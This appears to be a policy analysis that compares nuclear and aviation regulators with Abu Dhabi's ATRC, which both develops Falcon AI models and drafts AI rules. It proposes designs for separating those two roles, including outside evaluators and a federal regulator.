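In 1974 Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both developed and regulated nuclear power. The Senate Committee on Government Operations' report on the bill, *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), presents the split partly as a response to growing criticism of these two roles. The committee described the regulatory staff as "weak and undernourished" compared with the development side. Regulators made up 1,400 of the AEC's 7,439 employees and in 1974 received 14 per cent of the combined budget for regulation and civilian reactor development.

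That share had been only 3.8 per cent in 1969, however, and the regulators' budget had grown much faster than the number of plants in operation or planned, so their position was already improving when Congress acted. Safety was also not the only motive for the split. According to the NRC, Nixon asked for an agency that could concentrate on licensing during the energy crisis, and presumably do it faster.

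According to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025), President Ford signed the law on 11 October 1974, and the two new agencies opened the following January. The NRC took over regulation, and the Energy Research and Development Administration took over development.

The original bill would have left the new regulator dependent on the development agency or outside contractors for safety research. The Senate Committee on Government Operations gave the regulator its own researchers because it considered the separation incomplete without them. A body that advised Abu Dhabi on AI rules but relied on TII for every test result would have the weakness the committee was trying to avoid.

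The committee's bill also left a large gap in the regulator's licensing power. The regulator could license private plants and some of the government's demonstration reactors, but not the development agency's non-commercial research, which the committee relied on a safety official inside the agency to oversee. TII is a government laboratory, so copying the American split exactly could leave it largely checking itself.

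Unlike ATRC, the AEC was a regulator. A company could not run a reactor without the AEC's permission, so the AEC's mistakes could take effect directly. ATRC licenses nobody, and its bad advice can do harm only if the Executive Council accepts it. The closest parallel is the AEC's silence towards Congress, because the AEC had the facts and was reporting to people who needed them to make decisions.

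### The US Federal Aviation Administration

A 1958 law made the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responsible for both keeping American civil aviation safe and promoting it. Critics attacked this dual mandate after a ValuJet airliner crashed in May 1996, according to Flying's *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA’s Original ‘Dual Mandate’?*. Congress changed the law that October.

The US Congress made safety and security the FAA's highest priority and deleted some promotional language, but it kept a duty to encourage the development of civil aeronautics. The usual description of this change, that Congress removed the promotional mandate, is therefore only partly right. House and Senate negotiators wrote that they did not intend to change the FAA's organisation or functions. They wanted to address "any public perceptions that might exist" of a conflict, and did not claim that promotion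 had made flying less safe.

The FAA therefore provides little evidence that combining the roles causes accidents. It is also an imperfect comparison for ATRC, because it approves aircraft that other organisations build. It has regulatory power, which ATRC lacks, and has no product of its own to protect.

ATRC's case is useful as a warning about easy reforms. The Executive Council could add a sentence to ATRC's list of functions making safety its first priority. An engineer with safety concerns could then cite that sentence, which would help somewhat, but the same organisation would still build the models and draft the rules.

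### Japan's nuclear safety agency

Before the Fukushima accident of March 2011, Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency was part of the industry ministry, which promoted nuclear power. An independent commission appointed by the Japanese parliament to investigate the accident interviewed 1,167 people and concluded that it was "manmade" (National Diet of Japan, *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission*, 2012).

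NISA and the plant's operator, TEPCO, had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity there. NISA knew that TEPCO had not prepared for this, but gave it no specific instructions to prepare. NISA also told power companies that they did not need to consider a complete loss of power because it was unlikely, and then asked them to write a report explaining why.

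The commission called NISA's independence from politicians, the ministries promoting nuclear power and the operators "a mockery". It got the evidence of collusion only by using parliament's power to demand documents, after NISA had failed to answer several requests. Abu Dhabi has no elected parliament with that power.

It is hard to say how much NISA's place inside the ministry contributed to the accident, because the commission also blamed the regulators' lack of expertise, a powerful industry lobby and outdated laws. In his foreword, the chairman also blamed habits of obedience that he considered typically Japanese. A separate agency with the same poorly informed staff might have given in to the companies too.

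Japan's industry ministry promoted nuclear power, but private companies like TEPCO ran the reactors. ATRC is closer to the product because it owns the laboratory that its rules would cover. However, NISA, Japan's nuclear safety regulator, was supposed to enforce safety at every plant and failed. ATRC has no such job for AI, so it could not fail in the same way.

All three bodies are well known partly because of accidents or scandals. There are few inquiries into combined agencies that work without incident, and the NRC credits even the AEC with 20 years of conscientious regulation. The American and Japanese nuclear cases are good evidence that an organisation with a technology to promote can hide or soften bad news, but they do not show how often this happens.

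### The OECD's standard for state-owned companies

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a more general standard for states that own businesses, the *Recommendation of the Council on Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises*. The 2015 text replaced a 2005 version and was last revised in May 2024. According to Bright Law's *Corporate governance and state-owned enterprises*, the guidelines call on governments to separate their role as owner clearly from their role as regulator, so that state and private companies compete on equal terms. The guidelines are not legally binding, and the UAE is not an OECD member.

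This principle is about fair competition more than safety. It applies most directly to AI71, which sells software in the same market as G42's Inception and whose parent, ATRC, can draft rules for that market. It fits ATRC itself less well, because ATRC is a government council and does not enforce rules. A biased rule could take business from AI71's competitors even if ATRC only wrote it and another body signed it, though one could argue that this separation satisfies the principle.

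### A dangerous discovery a week before launch

Suppose TII plans to release a new open model at a national event attended by ministers and foreign guests. It has trained the model on manuals from the country's utilities to help engineers with repairs. A week before the event, a tester discovers that the model can also plan a workable attack on the control systems of a desalination plant. The UAE gets much of its drinking water from such plants. The model is far less capable overall than frontier models, but no other open model was trained on those manuals.

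On the first day, only the tester and a few colleagues know. They tell the head of their research centre, who asks them to repeat the test. By the third day TII's chief executive and ATRC's Secretary-General probably know as well, because a delay would affect the event. AI71's sales staff may hear only that the date is uncertain.

TII probably has no legal duty to tell anyone outside ATRC, and it could argue that the Seoul pledge does not cover this model. ATRC's next quarterly report could be two months away. A responsible manager might well call the UAE Cybersecurity Council, which would badly want to know, but the call would be voluntary.

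Law No. 14 does not specify who approves the release of a model. TII's chief executive and the Secretary-General would most likely decide, and they might consult Sheikh Khaled because the event is so public. They could postpone the release, or demonstrate the model on stage and keep the weights private. The most tempting choice would be to spend a few days retraining the model to refuse to discuss attacks and then publish it on schedule, but this would be a poor safeguard because users could undo the retraining.

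They would have strong reason to wait, because an attack on the country's water would be a disaster for the state that owns the laboratory. But the evidence would still be incomplete, while the cost of cancelling would be obvious. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, which investigated a partial meltdown in Pennsylvania in 1979, found a similar problem in reactor licensing. The full safety review took place only after a company had spent or committed hundreds of millions of dollars, which could make officials reluctant to order major changes.

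If the managers chose quick retraining, the tester could object inside TII and then try to reach ATRC's board. Under the founding law in the Government of Abu Dhabi's gazette, the board's chairman may invite anyone to a meeting, but guests cannot vote. A complaint to the Abu Dhabi Accountability Authority might fail, because the managers may not have broken any written rule, and talking to a newspaper would risk prosecution. Members of the Executive Council could object only if somebody told them in time. The public could object on launch day, but people would already be copying the weights by then.

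A separate regulator can still fail to act on warnings. In 1978 an NRC inspector raised the problem of reactor operators shutting off emergency cooling water, and for about five months he got nowhere. He then went directly to two commissioners, who thought the matter deserved further study. They met him one week before the Three Mile Island accident, in which the operators cut the flow of emergency water to a trickle. Still, the inspector worked for an organisation that was separate from the power companies and could give them orders, an advantage the tester in Abu Dhabi would not have.

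The discovery would matter for policy even if TII postponed the launch. ATRC would have learned that a fairly small model can be dangerous if trained on the right material, which is what anyone writing a testing rule needs to know. It could tell the Executive Council and propose tests for such models. It could also stay silent, because the story would embarrass TII and the rule would slow it down. If it stayed silent, the Executive Council would be deciding on AI policy without knowing about the most relevant incident in the country. The AEC put Congress in much the same position in 1971.

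### The case for keeping the roles together

A small state has few people who understand large models, and many of those in Abu Dhabi work for TII. They know how the tests work and how easily a developer could cheat on them. Excluding them from policymaking could produce rules that are both burdensome and useless. The nuclear cases support this objection. The AEC's own researchers found the cooling problem, and the National Diet of Japan's commission concluded that the industry had captured the regulators because they lacked expertise.

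This is a good reason to consult TII but a weaker reason to let its parent, ATRC, write the rules. TII's researchers could give evidence, comment on a draft and explain their tests while someone else decided what went into the text. The drafters would need enough expertise to challenge TII's claims. They could perhaps get it by hiring some of TII's staff or paying researchers at MBZUAI, though that would take time and money. Until Abu Dhabi had such a team, a draft from ATRC with a published outside review might be better than one from an office that knew nothing about AI.

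Public ownership might also remove the temptation to cut corners. TII has no private shareholders demanding a quick return. If Falcon helped someone attack a hospital in Abu Dhabi, the government that owns TII would have to deal with the consequences, whereas a private developer could leave more of them to the public.

But the AEC had no shareholders either, and it still wanted to protect its programmes and its standing with the President. A public laboratory can care about such things as much as a company cares about profit. ATRC also has a financial interest through VentureOne and its investments. Criminals anywhere can use open weights, but a government bears only the harm that happens at home, so public ownership gives ATRC a stronger reason to prevent attacks in the UAE than in Brazil or Indonesia.

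The strongest practical objection is that Falcon may be too weak to justify any of this. A full licensing system for the models released so far would be a waste. ATRC may even be a relatively impartial adviser on frontier models, because strict rules for very large training runs would not currently affect it, while OpenAI or Anthropic would have much more at stake.

ATRC's interests conflict more sharply with rules that would apply to smaller models, such as tests for dangerous skills in a specialised field, limits on open weights or restrictions on the use of hospital records. These are also the rules most likely to matter for Falcon. ATRC's advice could affect other developers' models too, because any emirate rule would presumably cover companies that train in Abu Dhabi. Separating the roles of model builder and policy adviser would be easier now than after TII has trained a much larger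 model and has a launch to protect.

Separating the two roles need not be expensive. The Senate Committee on Government Operations expected the two new American agencies to add only about $4 million a year in net costs, although the regulator alone would have an operating budget of about $125 million. Most of the staff and laboratories already existed. Abu Dhabi would have to build more from scratch, but a small office that drafts rules needs far fewer people than a nuclear regulator.

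Private developers influence rules as well. Japanese power companies fought new safety requirements through their lobby, and an American industry group helped delay better instruments for reactor control rooms before the Three Mile Island accident. Excluding ATRC from the discussion could give more influence to foreign companies with larger budgets and less interest in the emirate's welfare. ATRC at least has to answer to the Executive Council for what it proposes.

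Officials know that a company's lobbyist represents the company and can discount the advice accordingly. A draft from ATRC comes from a government body, so ATRC's interest in the outcome is easier to overlook. TII could keep its influence by submitting its views as a developer, on the same terms as G42 and OpenAI. If it did so publicly, outsiders could also compare its requests with the final rule.

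The hardest objection to answer is that separation may change little in Abu Dhabi if the same leaders appoint both bodies. Sheikh Khaled chairs ATRC's board and the Executive Council and is vice-chairman of AIATC. Staff in a new office might just write the advice he wanted. Even the American split did not change attitudes quickly. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island reported that, almost five years after the NRC opened, one NRC commissioner thought the agency was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry". The Japanese commission also warned that new names and new people would not be enough.

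A separate office could give a leader better information, though it could not stop one who was determined to release a model. Its staff would not depend on Falcon's success for promotion, and their job would be to find problems that TII had missed or played down. In the desalination case, Sheikh Khaled might receive two reports that disagreed about the danger, instead of one that recommended going ahead. He could ignore the warning, but he would know that he was taking a risk. The benefit would be smaller than that of truly independent oversight, and it depends on a leader who wants to hear bad news, but it is still substantial for a government with good reason to avoid a disaster. The UAE thought separation worthwhile for nuclear power, where its regulator is a different body from the company that runs the reactors.

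## How the UAE split builder from regulator in nuclear power, and what a split would take in AI

Sheikh Khalifa created the UAE's nuclear regulator as President of the UAE and its nuclear power company as Ruler of Abu Dhabi. In September 2009, he signed the federal law that established the regulator, the Federal Authority for Nuclear Regulation (FANR). In December, he founded the Emirates Nuclear Energy Corporation (ENEC) to build and own the country's reactors. Nawah, a joint venture between ENEC and the Korea Electric Power Corporation (KEPCO), operates ENEC's four reactors at Barakah, on the Gulf coast.

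A federal body therefore regulates a company that an emirate founded, and the regulator is older than the company. In AI, by contrast, TII had already been publishing Falcon models for three years when the UAE approved a federal AI authority.

### FANR's powers, money and staff

FANR's powers come from the UAE's *Federal Law by Decree No. 6 of 2009* (2009). The federal Cabinet appoints its board of at least seven people for renewable three-year terms. All must be qualified Emiratis, and none may take part in the nuclear business, even indirectly. Officials said at the time that the ban also covered members' families, according to The National's *New law sets UAE's nuclear age in motion*. Under a rule like this, Al Bannai could not have helped regulate AI while he chaired AI71.

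The Cabinet can remove FANR's board members only for listed reasons, such as incapacity, a serious conviction or misconduct. But one of those reasons, conduct against FANR's interests, is vague enough to cover an unpopular decision.

FANR receives money from the government and from licence fees, which the Cabinet approves. By 2011 its board had backed a plan to raise most of its budget from fees, and the Department of Finance examined its spending in some detail. ENEC may therefore pay for much of its own supervision, but it cannot set the fees or choose the inspectors.

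Nobody may build or run a reactor in the UAE without a licence from FANR, and the law's definition of an operator includes government bodies. An applicant must submit detailed evidence of safety and any information FANR asks for, including trade secrets. Inspectors can enter a site at any time without notice. If safety gets worse, FANR must order the operator to cut back its activities, and its board can suspend or revoke the licence. Running a nuclear facility without a licence can bring up to a year in prison, a fine of 1 million to 10 million dirhams (about $272,000 to $2.7 million), or both.

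The law also requires FANR to give the public access to its licences, the reasons for its licensing decisions, summaries of inspection findings and any penalties. FANR may withhold confidential or security-related details. Its annual report for 2025 records 36 inspections at Barakah and more than 800 at other sites, according to Aletihad's *FANR highlights nuclear safety, security achievements in 2025 Annual Report* (2026). ATRC's founding law does not require it to publish even totals like these, which are less useful to outsiders than inspectors' findings.

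FANR began by hiring foreigners. Its first director general, William Travers, had been a senior official at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), according to World Nuclear News' *UAE adopts nuclear law*. Other experienced regulators came from abroad and trained young Emiratis on the job. Outside consultancies did half the work of reviewing ENEC's application to build the plant, about 18 person-years.

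By February 2026 FANR had 245 staff, 79 per cent of them Emirati, and had qualified more than 90 inspectors, according to Aletihad's *UAE met nuclear non-proliferation obligations, 78% of inspectors UAE nationals* (2026). The 36 inspections at Barakah took almost 1,300 person-days, or about a year's work for six people. Much of FANR's other work concerns hospitals and companies that use radiation.

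### What the international reviewers found

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body, sent thirteen regulators from twelve countries to review FANR in December 2011, at the UAE's request. Its *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to the United Arab Emirates* (2011) calls FANR's effective independence "high and satisfactory". The team based this judgment on the law and on interviews with staff at FANR and ENEC. FANR's managers assured the reviewers that they would put safety ahead of ENEC's schedule, but they had not yet had to choose between the two.

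The reviewers also found weaknesses. They could not find any way to appeal FANR's decisions to a court or another outside body. A company that lost its case could only ask the same board to reconsider, and the 2019 text of the law kept that arrangement. The reviewers considered FANR's many foreign experts a vulnerability as well as a strength, because FANR would lose their skills if they left.

A second team visited in early 2015 and found that the UAE had dealt with 43 of the 48 findings, according to the IAEA (2015). The team urged the government to finish a system of fines. The UAE Cabinet set penalties for licence breaches that year in *Cabinet Resolution No. 27 of 2015* (2015). But in June 2026 FANR was still drafting a broader regulation on enforcement, according to Gulf Today's *IAEA chief praises UAE nuclear safety and incident resilience* (2026).

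Another IAEA team came after a drone strike in May 2026 cut outside power to one of the reactors. It found the response effective (World Nuclear News, *IAEA says Barakah drone-strike response was effective*, 2026) and called for stronger emergency readiness and coordination (EconoTimes, *Gargash Welcomes IAEA Review of UAE's Barakah Plant Response*, 2026). If someone used Falcon in an attack, the UAE would have no comparable body to ask to send a team to TII.

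### The first operating licence

In March 2015 ENEC applied for a licence to operate the first reactors, and it planned to start producing power in 2017. In May 2017 it delayed the start to 2018, partly to improve the skills of the plant's staff, according to Nuclear Engineering International. That September, the energy minister promised that the reactor would be running in 2018.

FANR did not issue the licence in time. In January 2018 its director general, Christer Viktorsson, said the reactor was almost technically ready but Nawah was not, and he would not predict when it would be. Viktorsson considered the organisation more important than the equipment, and Gulf Business' *UAE nuclear plant operator not ready to get licence* (2018) reports that FANR needed to be confident that all of Nawah's staff could run the reactor in all circumstances and handle an emergency.

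That May, Nawah moved fuel loading to late 2019 or early 2020 after reviewing its own readiness (World Nuclear News' *Barakah 1 start-up schedule revised for operator training*). In March 2019, Viktorsson said FANR was "not yet ready to issue the operating licence" (World Nuclear News' *FANR in final stages of Barakah licensing process*). Before issuing the licence in early 2020, FANR reviewed a 14,000-page application, carried out more than 185 inspections and asked for about 2,000 further pieces of information (World Nuclear News' *Barakah 1 receives operating licence*).

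This is good evidence that an Emirati regulator can delay a prestigious state project after a minister publicly promised a date. It is weaker evidence of what would happen in an open conflict, because ENEC and Nawah announced the main delays themselves and agreed that the staff needed more time. FANR has apparently never had to refuse a licence to an operator that insisted it was ready.

### Doubts about FANR's independence

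Abdulkhaleq Abdulla, a political scientist at United Arab Emirates University, doubted in 2009 that the rules on conflicts of interest would work. The UAE already had many such laws, he told The National, "but by the day we see it at all levels of the Government" (*Independent regulator to monitor UAE nuclear power*). The licensing record since then is better than he feared, although it does not show what happens in private.

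The law is ambiguous about FANR's purpose. It requires the authority to "regulate and develop" the nuclear sector, which gives it some of the promotional role that the US Congress tried to separate from regulation in 1974. But the law gives priority to safety and FANR owns no reactor, so its conflict of interest is much milder than ATRC's.

FANR is also less separate from the country's leadership than its board rules suggest. Under the law the board appoints the director general, but in June 2026 the President appointed Hamad Al Kaabi by federal decree, according to Zawya's *UAE President issues a federal decree appointing Director General* (2026). An amendment after 2019 may have changed the procedure, or the board may have proposed him first. Al Kaabi long represented the UAE at the IAEA and knows the subject well, but the President who appointed him is also the Ruler of Abu Dhabi, the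 emirate that founded ENEC.

Critics of the Barakah project have complained about secrecy too. Some counterfeit Korean parts apparently went into the plant, and few details have emerged about whether they were replaced, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Workers also had to repair gaps in the concrete of two reactor buildings. ENEC says KEPCO found the gaps and ENEC then notified FANR, as its licence required (Power Technology's *Divided opinion inside the UAE's Barakah nuclear plant*). TII probably has no similar legal duty to report a dangerous model.

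### What made the split possible

The UAE had promised other countries that it would regulate nuclear power properly. In 2009 it joined the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a binding treaty whose members regularly submit reports for one another to review. It presented its latest report in April 2026, according to Aletihad's *UAE reinforces commitment to nuclear safety* (2026). No comparable treaty appears to bind the country on AI, and no other government reviews whether TII has kept its Seoul pledge.

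The UAE also needed foreign suppliers. It signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States in May 2009. Some members of Congress were dissatisfied with the agreement, and there were doubts about whether the UAE could oversee such a complex programme, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates (UAE)* (2012). Sheikh Khalifa signed the nuclear law in September, the agreement took effect on 17 December, and ENEC announced its choice of KEPCO ten days later. This sequence suggests that a credible regulator helped to reassure Washington. Justin Dargin, an energy specialist in Dubai, told The National in 2009 that international considerations had largely driven the law's strict requirements.

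TII needs American chips but designs and trains its own models. The United States has already eased its chip rules for the UAE without asking for safety tests. A foreign government could still make testing a condition of a future deal, but for now the push for an AI regulator would have to come mainly from the UAE's own leaders.

FANR could also use well-established inspection methods. It drew heavily on IAEA standards and NRC rules, and KEPCO's reactor suited this approach because Korean rules resemble American ones. Inspectors already knew how much radiation a worker could safely receive and which equipment had to survive an accident.

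AI has only part of such a science. Laboratories can test a model's skill at hacking or biology, and several developers have published limits for those skills. But experts have not agreed on how much danger is acceptable, and automated judges can produce different results when assessing which model is safest. There are also few established AI regulators to recruit from.

AI models are easier to test than reactors in one respect. A tester can attack the actual model thousands of times at little cost, but can't melt down a full-size reactor to see whether its emergency cooling works. A regulator could therefore learn a lot about a Falcon model in weeks. It would have to do so before release, because it couldn't shut down a published model the way an inspector can shut down an unsafe reactor.

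### Four designs for AI

Nobody seems to have published a plan for splitting ATRC's roles. The four designs, their ratings and their costs are therefore inferences from the UAE's laws and its experience with nuclear power. The staffing figures are rough guesses. The table rates each design against the five tests of independent oversight.

| Design | Separate appointment | Separate funding | Right to information | Technical skill | Power to require changes |
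|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move policy proposals out of ATRC | If ATRC's leaders do not choose its head | Yes | No | Some | No |
| Outside evaluator before release | If TII does not choose it | If TII does not pay | Under its contract | Yes | Only if the contract allows a delay |
| Federal regulator | Yes | Yes | Yes | After recruitment | Yes |
| Publication duties and rules on posts | No new overseer | No new overseer | Partly, for everyone | No | No |

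### Moving policy proposals out of ATRC

The Executive Council can transfer ATRC's functions by its own decision, so it could give the job of proposing research policy to another office without a new law. ATRC's power to draft legislation appears in separate articles of its founding law, so removing it cleanly would probably take an amendment signed by the Ruler.

AIATC is the obvious place to move the policy role because it already develops the emirate's AI policy, but several of its members help to run ATRC. A better choice would be a small office under the Executive Council whose head had no post at ATRC, G42 or any other developer. TII could then comment on drafts in writing, as other developers would.

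An office of ten people could probably do the work. The main drawback would be slower and sometimes less expert drafting in the first year or two, until the staff learned to question what developers told them. Congress separated regulation from development in the American nuclear programme for similar reasons, and the OECD's guidelines recommend separating the state's roles as owner and regulator. Abu Dhabi's 2019 research authority sent its proposals through a department that had no laboratory.

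This design would make lenient rules less likely but would not detect a dangerous model. In the desalination case, the new office would have no right to the tester's findings.

### An outside evaluator with access before release

TII could start this design with a contract that would give a qualified outside team the finished weights, a version of the model trained not to refuse dangerous requests, and the results of TII's own tests. The team could work on TII's computers so that the weights never left the building. Its findings would be only advice unless the contract also let it delay a release for a fixed period and publish a summary afterwards.

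An evaluator under contract to TII has a reason to be gentle if it wants to be hired again. The Ruler could avoid this by telling the Abu Dhabi Accountability Authority to choose and pay the evaluator. FANR's early years show that an Emirati body can hire expertise it lacks. The IAEA reviewers were satisfied with FANR's use of consultants because FANR's senior staff could judge the consultants' work, so the authority would need at least a few specialists of its own.

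If six people spent a month testing each of four major releases a year, the work would take two person-years. At $500,000 per person-year, including computing, that would cost about $1 million annually, a small sum beside the $300 million Al Bannai announced for open-source AI in 2024. Testing would also delay each launch by about a month, which matters more for a model tied to a national event.

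The Seoul commitments list testing by outsiders as good practice. An outside evaluator would be more likely than TII's managers to insist on a delay in the desalination case, but it might miss the problem if it didn't know the training data included utility manuals. The evaluator's contract should therefore cover the training data as well as the weights.

### A federal regulator that covers state developers

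This design needs a federal law, which the new federal authority for AI and data could propose. The most important clause would be the definition of a developer. The UAE's data protection law exempts government bodies, while its nuclear law explicitly covers them. An AI law with the data law's exemption would leave out ATRC and perhaps TII, but one with the nuclear law's wording would clearly include both. ENEC's licences are good evidence that a federal regulator can have authority over an Abu Dhabi state company.

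The law should give an AI regulator powers like FANR's but require faster decisions. FANR's licensing process took almost five years, which is too slow for a model that may be out of date in one. The nuclear law also requires FANR to match its controls to the size of the hazard, and an AI regulator could do the same. It might require only a short notice for most models, such as a small translation model trained by a university, and a full review with a deadline of perhaps 45 days for very large training runs or models trained on sensitive material.

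FANR's experience also suggests some changes. The AI law should allow appeals to a court and set penalties at the start instead of leaving them for years. Fines would be a weak threat to a state laboratory, since they would mostly move public money from one account to another, so the power to stop a release would matter more. The law should also leave out any duty to "develop" the industry. If the federal authority for AI and data is to promote AI, the inspectors would need a separate board and budget.

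A separate AI regulator in the UAE might need 20 to 30 specialists, at perhaps $10 million to $15 million a year. The EU AI Office had 36 people evaluating models from every developer that serves Europe, and the UAE has only a few developers that train large models. FANR's staff of 245 is a poor comparison because much of their work concerns medical and industrial radiation. Most of the AI specialists would probably have to come from abroad at first, as FANR's did.

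The EU already has a regulator of this kind. Of the four designs, this is the only one that could pass all five tests in the UAE, and only under the looser reading of separate appointment. The President would still stand above both the regulator and the emirate that owns TII. The regulator also could not stop Emiratis from downloading dangerous models made abroad, so it could reduce only the risks that UAE models add. That benefit is modest for today's Falcon models and would grow if TII trained a much larger one.

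### Publication duties and rules on holding several posts

ATRC's board could adopt publication duties immediately, and the Executive Council could make them binding on every developer it controls in the emirate. FANR's list is a good starting point. Adapted to AI, it would cover TII's safety framework, the results of its tests for dangerous abilities, and who approved each release and why. ATRC would also publish any AI rule it drafted and a list of the companies it owns. Officials could withhold details that would help an attacker, as they can at FANR.

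The rule on holding several posts could follow the one for FANR's board. Nobody who runs or chairs an AI developer would draft or vote on rules for developers. Al Bannai would have to choose between chairing AI71 and taking part in ATRC's AI proposals. Both he and Peng Xiao of G42 would leave the room when AIATC discussed such rules, though they could give evidence first. A complete ban on holding several posts would be harder to justify in a country with so few experts, and would deprive the government of some useful advice.

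Publication would need only a few staff. The main drawback is embarrassment, since TII would sometimes have to admit that a model had failed a test. The Seoul commitments already include publishing a framework, and the Accountability Authority's law has a clause on separating roles.

These duties would make the existing Accountability Authority more useful without creating a new overseer. If ATRC's board adopted a written rule on testing before release, the tester who found the desalination problem could bring the Authority a much stronger complaint.
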